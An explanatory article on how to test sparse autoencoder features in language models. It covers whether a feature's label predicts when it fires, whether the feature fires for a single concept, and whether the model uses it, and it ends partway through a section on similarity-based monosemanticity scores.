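# Scoring a sparse autoencoder feature on three questions: does its label predict firing, does it fire for one concept, and does the model use it?

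## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and the three claims a label makes about it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can understand. These parts are called features, or "latents" in some papers, and an SAE can have thousands or millions of them. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Another language model usually writes a short label for each feature, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Anyone who relies on a labelled feature assumes three things: the label predicts when the feature fires, the feature fires for one concept, and the model's output depends on the feature.

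### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of a unit called a neuron, and neurons are the obvious place to look for meaning.

Individual neurons are mostly hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active in academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a classic vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, and a reader can learn little from knowing that one is active.

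The usual explanation is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows superposition in small networks. One of them had to store five inputs of differing importance in two dimensions. When the inputs were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, with each input absent four times out of five, it stored four inputs as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

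This packing causes interference. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of others. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so the interference stays low, and the network's nonlinear steps filter out some of what remains. A neuron in such a network overlaps with many concept directions and responds to all of them.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons can arise even where concepts do not outnumber neurons, and that methods like the SAE can find readable features where there is no superposition. Readable SAE features are therefore weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem.

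### From activations to features

If concepts lie along directions, and only a few are present at any moment, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did this for a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with a single layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language models at about the same time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, made the method famous. Anthropic published the paper in May 2024 and put it on arXiv in 2026.

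Their SAE has two steps. Write x for the model's activation vector at one token. The encoder computes a number for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The feature fires when the result is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

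Each dᵢ is a feature's decoder vector, c is a constant vector, and F is the number of features. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce.

For example, suppose x is the two-dimensional vector (3, 1), and a feature has encoder vector (1, 0), constant −1 and decoder vector (0.8, 0.6). The encoder gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the feature fires with strength 2 and adds (1.6, 1.2) to the reconstruction. Any part of the remaining (1.4, −0.2) that other features don't supply is reconstruction error.

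Training adjusts all these vectors to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalizes every active feature, and λ sets its strength. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ in this term, the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues define a feature's activation as the product fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, and its direction as dᵢ scaled to length one. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. As Barez and colleagues describe them, Top-k SAEs keep only the k largest values on each token, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, below which the feature counts as inactive.

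The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They reconstructed the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its result. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature label could describe.

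A feature therefore has two sides, an encoder vector that determines when it fires and a decoder vector that determines what it contributes when it does. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the two should be studied as a pair. Their evidence is that in the early layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, many features line up with recognisable input tokens and almost none with recognisable output tokens, while in the last layers the pattern is reversed. (In the Gemma 2 models, which use one shared table for input and output tokens, the two sides look much alike.) A description of one side can thus miss the other entirely, and nearly all labels describe the encoder's side.

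### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a language model, called the explainer, does the labeling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where every feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active and marked which tokens it fired on and how strongly. They gave the marked passages to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which returned a short description to serve as the feature's label. They put the price at $200 for a million features.

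The resulting label depends on the text sampled and on which firing passages the explainer is shown. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times in the whole sample and 15% never fired, so for many features there is little or nothing to show the explainer. Many pipelines show only the strongest firing passages, a strategy that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call MaxAct in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Paulo and colleagues found that labels made this way are specific and fit the strongest passages well, but often fail to cover the rest of the feature's firing. Passages drawn evenly from all strengths can instead produce labels that are too broad to be informative.

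The recipe never uses the model's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calls this kind of interpretation largely correlational, since it reveals the contexts in which a feature activates but not its downstream effects. For example, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its effect is easy to describe, but they found no simple description of the inputs on which it fires. Features can also be labeled by their effect on the output. The simplest way, according to Shu and colleagues, is to list the vocabulary words whose output vectors align best with the feature's decoder direction. These labels predict effects, so testing them on when the feature fires may be unfair.

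### Three claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | What a tester needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Label predictiveness: the label separates texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it does not | Texts, the feature's activations on them, and the label | Silence on texts that fit the label, or firing on texts that do not |
| Monosemanticity: the feature fires for one concept | Texts and activations, with the label left out | Firing texts that fall into unrelated groups |
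| Causal use: the model's output depends on the feature when it fires in ordinary processing | The running model and an intervention on it, such as ablation (removing the feature's contribution) | An output that stays the same when the contribution is gone |

Some definitions combine these claims. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so a unit with no effect on the model is not a feature. Templeton and colleagues, like Paulo and colleagues, use the word for any unit of the SAE's dictionary, which leaves each claim open until somebody tests it. This looser usage is more practical because an SAE's units come with no guarantee that the claims are true of them.

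Three invented features show that the claims are separate. Suppose one feature fires only on stitch counts in knitting patterns and on the names of Portuguese tax forms. The explainer happens to see both kinds of passage, and its label names both. The label then predicts firing without error, and ablating the feature worsens the model's predictions in both knitting patterns and tax guides. But the feature fires for two unrelated concepts, so the claim that it fires for one concept is false.

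A feature labeled "names of chess openings" could fire on those names and represent only that concept, yet play no part in what the model writes. If no later layer responds to the feature's decoder direction, ablating it doesn't change the output. An SAE can easily contain such a feature because it is trained to reconstruct whatever is in the activations, including information that the model computed but never used.

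Finally, a hypothetical feature for deadlines fires wherever a text gives a date by which something is due. If the feature is removed, the model stops predicting words like "late" and "extension". The explainer was given 40 passages, all from school calendars, and it labeled the feature "months of the year". A reader who trusts the label will wrongly expect the feature to fire on a history of March 1848 and not to fire on "hand this in by Friday".

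Each of these features satisfies two of the claims and fails the third. This shows that even two claims together do not imply the third, which is a stronger result than showing that no single claim implies another. How often real features behave like this is a separate statistical question about how strongly the scores correlate.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that actually fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the old label failed to activate it. The chess feature resembles those in the "selective-but-inert" regime proposed in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which fire very selectively but have no effect when ablated. The regime is a hypothesis, but the paper did find that its most selective features were not the ones with the largest causal effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang,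 Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a clearly described feature may have weak or unexpected effects. It also proposes checking whether a feature's effect is the same from one context to the next, which it seldom was in the SAEs studied.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and similarly distinguish whether a description predicts a feature's behaviour from whether the original model uses the feature. They write that the definitions of such outcomes "do not imply agreement". They do not list monosemanticity as a separate outcome. The knitting feature is a reason to do so, since it would get full marks on a test of the description alone.

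The words "in ordinary processing" matter because an intervention can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a model's internal state is three numbers and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the state (2, 0, 1) and input B the state (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between A and B but doesn't affect the output. The second affects the output but is zero for both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third. A feature with direction (1, 1, 0) has a component of (1, 1, 0) in state A and none in state B. Copying that component into state B changes the state to (1, 1, 0) and raises the output to 1, the same as for A. The feature distinguishes the inputs and the intervention succeeds, but it works by changing the second number, while the model's own difference in output came from the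 third. Establishing causal use therefore requires an intervention, but a successful intervention is not always enough.

The standard training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity. It includes no label, no measure of how similar the texts that activate a feature are, and no term for what the larger model goes on to write, so nothing in it makes the three claims hold together. Templeton and colleagues call the objective "only a proxy" for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. Sparsity can even make a label less accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", because a feature specific to that word fires instead. The sparsity penalty is lower with one active feature than with two, so training favours this substitution. The label "starts with S" is then wrong for "short", an exception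 few people would think to check.

### Separate checks in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Templeton and colleagues already treated firing and influence separately. For a handful of chosen features, they tried to establish specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and influence on behaviour, meaning that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour.

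To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well about 1,000 of each feature's activations matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, but weak ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Because this check starts from texts on which the feature fires, it cannot find texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had trouble rigorously measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature fires on texts that fit its description. As a basic check, they fed in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature fired strongly on each. They had also picked features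 with straightforward interpretations, so the high scores can't be used to estimate how well descriptions fit features across the whole dictionary.

To test influence, they used steering, which means setting a feature's activation to a chosen value. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The clearest example of the difference between the two questions is a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on a spelling mistake in English prose. The researchers noted that these results showed only that the feature responds to bugs. They then set the feature to three times its maximum on a correct program, and the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a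 faulty program, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given.

These experiments set the feature to values it does not take on its own, often on prompts where it was inactive, so they are better evidence of what its direction can do than of what the model relies on. Templeton and colleagues came closer to measuring how the model ordinarily uses a feature with another one, which fires on functions that add numbers. When Claude had to work out the result of code containing an addition, that feature was among the ten with the strongest attributions, which are estimates of how much each active feature contributed to the output.

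## Testing whether the label predicts when the feature fires

Of the three questions, whether the label predicts firing takes the least work to test. The tester needs only the label, some texts, and a record of where the feature fired in them, and doesn't have to examine the model's output. Usually, the tester gives the label to a second language model, the scorer, and measures how accurately it predicts where the feature fires. The score depends heavily on which texts are used and in what proportions, because a bad mix can give a poor label a high score.

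### From simulation to yes-or-no prediction

The method was first applied to neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to simulate the neuron, predicting how strongly it would activate on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the simulated and true activations. A score of 1 meant the two rose and fell together exactly, and 0 meant the explanation didn't help predict the activations.

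Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's researchers reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a score of at least 0.8. They also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation and could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test.

Neurons tend to activate rarely, so a random sample of text may contain almost nothing to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their university course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts with the strongest activations. This mixture became standard, but simulation on it tends to favour labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" will predict that the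 feature fires on every "stop", and can still reach a high correlation.

SAE features allow a simpler test. They are zero on nearly every token, so most of the variation in a feature's activation comes from whether it fires. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat the label as a binary classifier, which predicts that the feature fires on texts that fit the label and not on others. The label's recall is the share of firing texts that it fits. Its precision is the share of texts fitting the label that make the feature fire. For a feature that fires on "stop" after words like "don't" and "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" has full recall but low precision. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has full precision but lower recall, because it misses every "won't stop".

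Papers that evaluate features rather than labels often swap precision and recall, because they treat the feature as the classifier and the concept as the truth. If a feature does not fire on a text that contains its concept, this lowers the feature's recall and the label's precision.

### Running the test

1. Record the feature's activations on a large sample of ordinary text. Set aside the passages that the explainer will see, and test only on others.
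2. Sort the remaining firing passages by how strongly the feature fires, cut them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw the same number from each.
3. Add passages on which the feature does not fire.
4. Shuffle everything, give the scorer the label and the passages without the activations, and ask which passages activate the feature.
5. Compare the answers with the record.

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages where it fired, ten from each decile, and 100 where it didn't. Because the two groups are the same size, a scorer that guesses gets about half the passages right.

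The second step guards against labels that are too narrow. The passages that activate a feature most strongly usually resemble each other more than the rest do, so an explainer that sees only those describes only part of the feature's range. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got the label "the concept of a buffer" from the top passages. Passages from the whole range gave a label that also covered zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection (two scoring methods explained below), and the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. A test on only the top passages would not have revealed this difference.

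Sampling passages from the whole range can also make a label worse. For another feature, the top passages were about food, often leftovers, and the label the explainer wrote from them scored 0.89 on both methods. Given passages from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. The test should always cover the whole range, but it is worth writing labels from both kinds of sample and keeping the one that scores better. That label then needs a final score on fresh passages, since the first set helped to choose it.

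An average over the deciles can also hide where a label stops working. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a transcoder feature that fires inside Python documentation strings in its top seven deciles and in various unrelated text in the lower three. (A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but predicts a model component's output from its input.) Scoring each decile separately would show where the label stops matching the text.

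### Five scoring methods and the errors they miss

Besides simulation, Paulo and colleagues describe four ways to score a label as a classifier. Two of them give each passage a continuous value and compute the score as the AUROC, which is the chance that a random passage where the feature fires gets a higher value than a random passage where it doesn't. Guessing therefore again scores 0.5.

| Method | What the scorer does | Score | Errors it tends to miss |
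|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | Correlation with the true activations | A label that is too broad |
| Detection | Judges whether a whole passage activates the feature | Share of correct answers | The wrong token in the right kind of passage |
| Fuzzing | Sees passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are right | Share of correct answers | The wrong kind of passage, if the tokens are right |
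| Surprisal | Computes how much more probable the passage becomes when the label precedes it | AUROC | The wrong token in a passage on the right subject |
| Embedding | Turns label and passage into vectors and measures their similarity | AUROC | The right topic with the wrong word or grammar |

Surprisal scoring gives each passage x the value log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀), where z is the feature's label and z₀ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". A useful label should raise the probability of passages where the feature fires more than that of passages where it doesn't. A fifth new method, intervention scoring, concerns the feature's effect on the model's output rather than when the feature fires.

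The scoring methods can give the same label very different scores. One label described verbs that connect a subject to further information, usually in formal or descriptive prose. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits the label and a marked noun does not. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because nearly any English passage contains a linking verb. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily distinguish a marked web address from other marked text, but a simulator has to predict which part of the address activates the feature.

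Over 800 labels, the rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.79 between surprisal and embedding, but only 0.15 between surprisal and simulation. Fuzzing and simulation mostly measure whether the label picks out the right tokens, while surprisal and embedding mostly measure whether it picks out the right kind of passage. Detection falls between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels against passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32).

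Detection and fuzzing together are thus a reasonable minimum, and they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against at least $3,600 for simulation. If a label scores well on fuzzing but badly on detection, it probably names the right words but leaves out the context in which the feature fires on them.

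A label with perfect scores on both can still contain errors. Quirke and colleagues show a transcoder feature whose label, about the verb "search" and its variants, scores perfectly. One of the passages where the feature fires is a list of books with "Search" in two titles, but the feature does not fire on one of them. Detection misses this error because the feature does fire somewhere in the passage.

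### A high score and a rare feature

If a scorer in a detection test is right on 90 of 100 firing passages and 90 of 100 silent ones, its accuracy, precision and recall are all 90%. Suppose the same label has the same error rates on a million passages of natural text, where the feature fires on one passage in a thousand. The scorer would correctly flag 900 firing passages and wrongly flag 99,900 silent ones. Accuracy and recall would still be 90%, but precision would fall to about 0.9%.

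| | Test set, feature fires | Test set, feature silent | Natural text, feature fires | Natural text, feature silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer judges that the label fits | 90 | 10 | 900 | 99,900 |
| Scorer judges that it does not fit | 10 | 90 | 100 | 899,100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Recall and accuracy are still 90%. But the label now fits 100,800 passages, and the feature fires on only 900 of them, so precision has dropped from 90% to 0.9%. Someone who expects the feature to fire on a passage that fits the label will be wrong about 111 times out of 112.

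In general, if r is the label's recall, q the share of silent texts that it wrongly fits, and p the share of natural texts on which the feature fires (the base rate), then

precision = r·p / (r·p + q·(1 − p)).

On a half-and-half test set, the base rate p is 0.5, but almost no SAE feature fires anywhere near that often. Paulo and colleagues found that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. The base rate has to be for the same unit that the scorer judges. A feature that fires on 0.1% of *tokens*, scattered at random, fires somewhere in about 3% of 32-token passages. At that rate, the precision in the example would be 23%, compared with 0.9% at a base rate of 0.1% and 90% on the half-and-half test set.

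Changing the scoring formula does not help if the test set stays the same. Quirke and colleagues note that accuracy can mislead when features are inactive far more often than active, so they report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But they compute it on 50 firing and 50 silent passages, a test set without that imbalance. In the example above, F1 is 0.90 on the test set and 0.018 on the natural text. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on firing and silent texts, is 0.90 on both because it does not depend on the base rate.

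A small test set can't establish precision either. If the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 silent passages, the true rate q could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 90% recall and a base rate of one in a thousand, that would mean a precision of 3%. To be fairly sure that q is below 0.1%, which would put precision at roughly one half, a tester needs about 3,000 silent passages without an error. It is easier to search ordinary text for passages that fit the label and count how often the feature fires on them. A hundred such passages give the precision to within about ten percentage points.

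Some false positives will be the scorer's mistakes, so it is worth reading a few before concluding that the label is wrong.

The kind of silent passage matters as well as the number. A random passage seldom contains the word "stop", so the too-broad label "the word 'stop'" will make almost no errors on random passages. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". Harder counterexamples include passages that contain the same token but don't activate the feature, and passages that activate other features with similar decoder directions. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of labels failed to distinguish such features. A report of a detection score should therefore state where its silent passages came from. The score also depends on the scorer and the layout of the test.

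### Texts that fit the label while the feature stays silent

Tests that start from firing passages are good at finding firings that the label does not cover, and worse at finding texts that fit the label while the feature stays silent. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, observe that detection and fuzzing give low scores to labels that are too narrow and can give high ones to labels that are slightly too broad, while methods that generate new text from the label do the reverse. (The FADE framework has a metric for each, called responsiveness and clarity.)

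In generation scoring, a language model writes new texts to fit the label, and the tester runs them through the SAE. EleutherAI tested 300 labels with ten texts each and found that, for a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature publicly labeled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all, and it turned out to respond to a much narrower topic, the programming language Dart. Generation scoring can still pass a label that is too broad. If a feature fires only on "don't stop" but is labeled "stop", the model may happen to write only texts containing "don't stop", and the label then passes.

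In the Dart case the label was at fault, but a feature can also fail to fire on texts that any accurate description of its firing passages would include. A test based on labels can't tell these two faults apart. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) solved this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving the label out. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired, including the ten on which it fired most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini with the firing tokens marked and asked for new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts, about ten per feature, on which it fires.

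They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they scored had high sensitivity. The correlation between sensitivity and an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a label predicts firing, was only 0.24. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

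To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, human annotators compared texts with a feature's real firing passages without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real passages, and rated only one "unrelated". For texts that did activate the feature, 83% were judged indistinguishable, but that sample had only 24 texts. One of the three authors helped with the annotation, though the blinding makes that less of a concern.

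The 82 features are about 6% of the well-scored ones, but that percentage does not describe the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they started with. They dropped every feature with fewer than 15 firing passages in 2 million tokens, and every feature that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its own passages when these were cut to about 20 tokens. Without the second filter, a feature that depends on long context would look insensitive just because it lacked that context. Both filters remove features that one might expect to be fragile, so the share across the whole SAE could well be higher, but it can't be estimated from these data.

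Some of the 82 may also be more sensitive than their scores indicate. With ten texts per feature, a feature whose true sensitivity is 0.7 will score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. And three of the eight well-scored features that never fired on the new texts may have failed because those texts began with the triggering words, which gave the model no context. A tester who wants to reject a particular feature for low sensitivity should generate more than ten texts and place the triggering words later in each one.

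### Feature absorption and other causes of silence

A feature can fail to fire on text that matches its label, and one known reason is that a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for "short" may fire in place of the feature for words starting with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity penalty, which favours absorption when one concept always comes with another.

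Let s and w be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The model's activation is s on other S-words and s + w on "short". An SAE with one feature per concept has to fire both on "short", at a penalty of 2λ. If the second feature's decoder vector is s + w instead, that feature alone reconstructs the activation exactly, and the penalty is λ√2, or about 1.41λ. The first feature must then not fire on "short", and it won't if its encoder vector is s − w, because (s − w)·(s + w) = 0. It still fires on every other S-word, because (s − w)·s = 1. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favors a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short".

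Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial concepts, one of which appeared only together with another, and it learned this arrangement. They then found the same arrangement in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, whose feature for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but missed "short". Compared with that feature, the "short" feature's decoder direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before ablating it.

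They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. To measure it, they trained a probe (a simple linear classifier on the model's activations) for each first letter. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly even though the letter's own features did not fire and some other feature supplied the letter's direction. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) includes a version of this test. The test requires a concept whose members can be listed, such as words that start with S. No such list exists for a feature labeled "deception", where an unnoticed gap would do more harm.

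A feature can fail to fire on tokens that fit its label for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports examples in SAEs with fewer than about 50 active features per token. The features for a letter fired on only 9–70% of that letter's tokens, and no other feature absorbed the rest. These SAEs had no feature for the letter.

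A Top-k SAE allows only k features per token, so a feature can also drop out because others overtake it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts without changing their meaning and checked which features of GPT-2 SAEs still fired. Among rarer features, which fired on 0.5–5% of the activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, even though the reconstruction improved. Firings closest to the cutoff vanished in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss may be legitimate, because a feature for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes that word.

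These results disagree with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rose with the number of active features per token. They also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, whereas dictionary size made almost no difference in the experiments on GPT-2. The two studies used SAEs of different types and very different sizes. Tian and colleagues also built their texts mostly from strong firings, while Huang and colleagues counted weak firings near the cutoff, which are the easiest to lose. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Until someone tests them separately, a tester should measure sensitivity on the SAE at hand rather than infer it from the SAE's settings.

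### Features that fire where the label does not apply

The opposite error is common with ambitious labels. To find "reasoning" features, researchers often compare activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text and keep the features that differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let's", so a feature that fires on those words would also be selected.

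Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this by token injection. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and found the tokens on which each fired most strongly. They inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary web text, for instance as three single tokens or one three-token phrase, and measured the change in the feature's activation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. If a feature tracks reasoning, adding a word like "wait" to a web page should hardly change its activation.

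Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, including those with effects as weak as d = 0.2. If only large effects (d of at least 0.8) are counted, the share in the 14 main combinations ranges from 23% to 66%, with an average of 44%. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest effect among several ways of inserting the tokens, which biases the result towards finding a response. The lower figures are therefore safer to quote, and they are still evidence against the label "reasoning".

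The remaining features did not respond to a few words, so Ma and colleagues gave 248 of them a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro read the passages where each feature fired and proposed what it might be detecting. It then wrote texts that matched the proposal but contained no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning passages without changing their content. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature reached more than half of its maximum activation, and a reworded passage counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

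Ten rounds of deliberate attack is a much stricter standard than a detection score, and perhaps few labels would meet it. To interpret a failure, a tester would want to run the same attack on features whose labels nobody doubts. The conclusion is also limited to single features that researchers picked by contrast, and Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could be spread over many features. A feature that fires only on "Let's break down" and its variants may well fire for a single concept, though not the one in its label.

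## Testing whether the feature fires for one concept

A feature can be monosemantic even if its label is wrong. The invented knitting feature isn't monosemantic, but its label predicts firing perfectly because it names both of the unrelated concepts the feature fires for. A test of monosemanticity should therefore use the texts the feature fires on, without the label.

There is also a practical reason to test this without relying on a label. A score that depends on a label mixes the quality of the feature with the quality of the explainer, its prompt and the examples it was given, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They also question whether an interpretable feature needs a meaning that fits into a short phrase. They define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts on which it fires from texts on which it does not.

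Not every published measure of monosemanticity meets this standard:

| Method | What the tester compares | Label or stated concept needed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Firing texts, as vectors from a separate model | None |
| Latent coherence | The sets of SAE features active on each firing input | None |
| Odd-one-out test | Firing texts with one silent text mixed in | None |
| Multi-concept labels | Several labels, each written for one cluster of firing texts | Labels written during the test |
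| Concept separability | The feature's activations on several known classes of text | A set of classes |
| Purity | The feature's ranking of texts, against a concept | One concept, usually the label |

### Similarity of the firing texts

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The simplest test is to collect texts on which the feature fires, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of their vectors (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular), and take the average.

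Pach and colleagues (2025) developed a weighted version for images in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Let aₙ be the feature's activation on input n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ the similarity of inputs n and m. The score is the weighted average

Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

over all pairs of different inputs, so pairs that both activate the feature strongly count most. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would push the score of any rarely firing feature close to zero, so anyone who reimplements it should check the denominator.)

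To validate the score, researchers showed people two sets of images and asked which was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the two sets' scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56% when they differed by less than 0.1, so a small difference in score is weak evidence that one feature is more focused than another.

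Text is harder, because a word needs its context and the feature may fire on only one token of a passage. Paulo and Belrose tested a text version, which measures whether a firing text lies closer to other firing texts than to silent ones. With an off-the-shelf embedding model, its scores correlated at only 0.42 with human performance on an odd-one-out test (described below). They suspect that the model handled the marks around the firing tokens poorly. Fine-tuning the model raised the correlation to 0.78, but they used about 300 features that already scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so the fine-tuned model learned what counts as similar from features with good labels.

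### A second meaning that the average hides

Suppose a tester has 20 texts on which the feature fires, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a topic and 0.2 if they do not. These texts make 190 pairs.

| Split between two topics | Pairs within a topic | Pairs across topics | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
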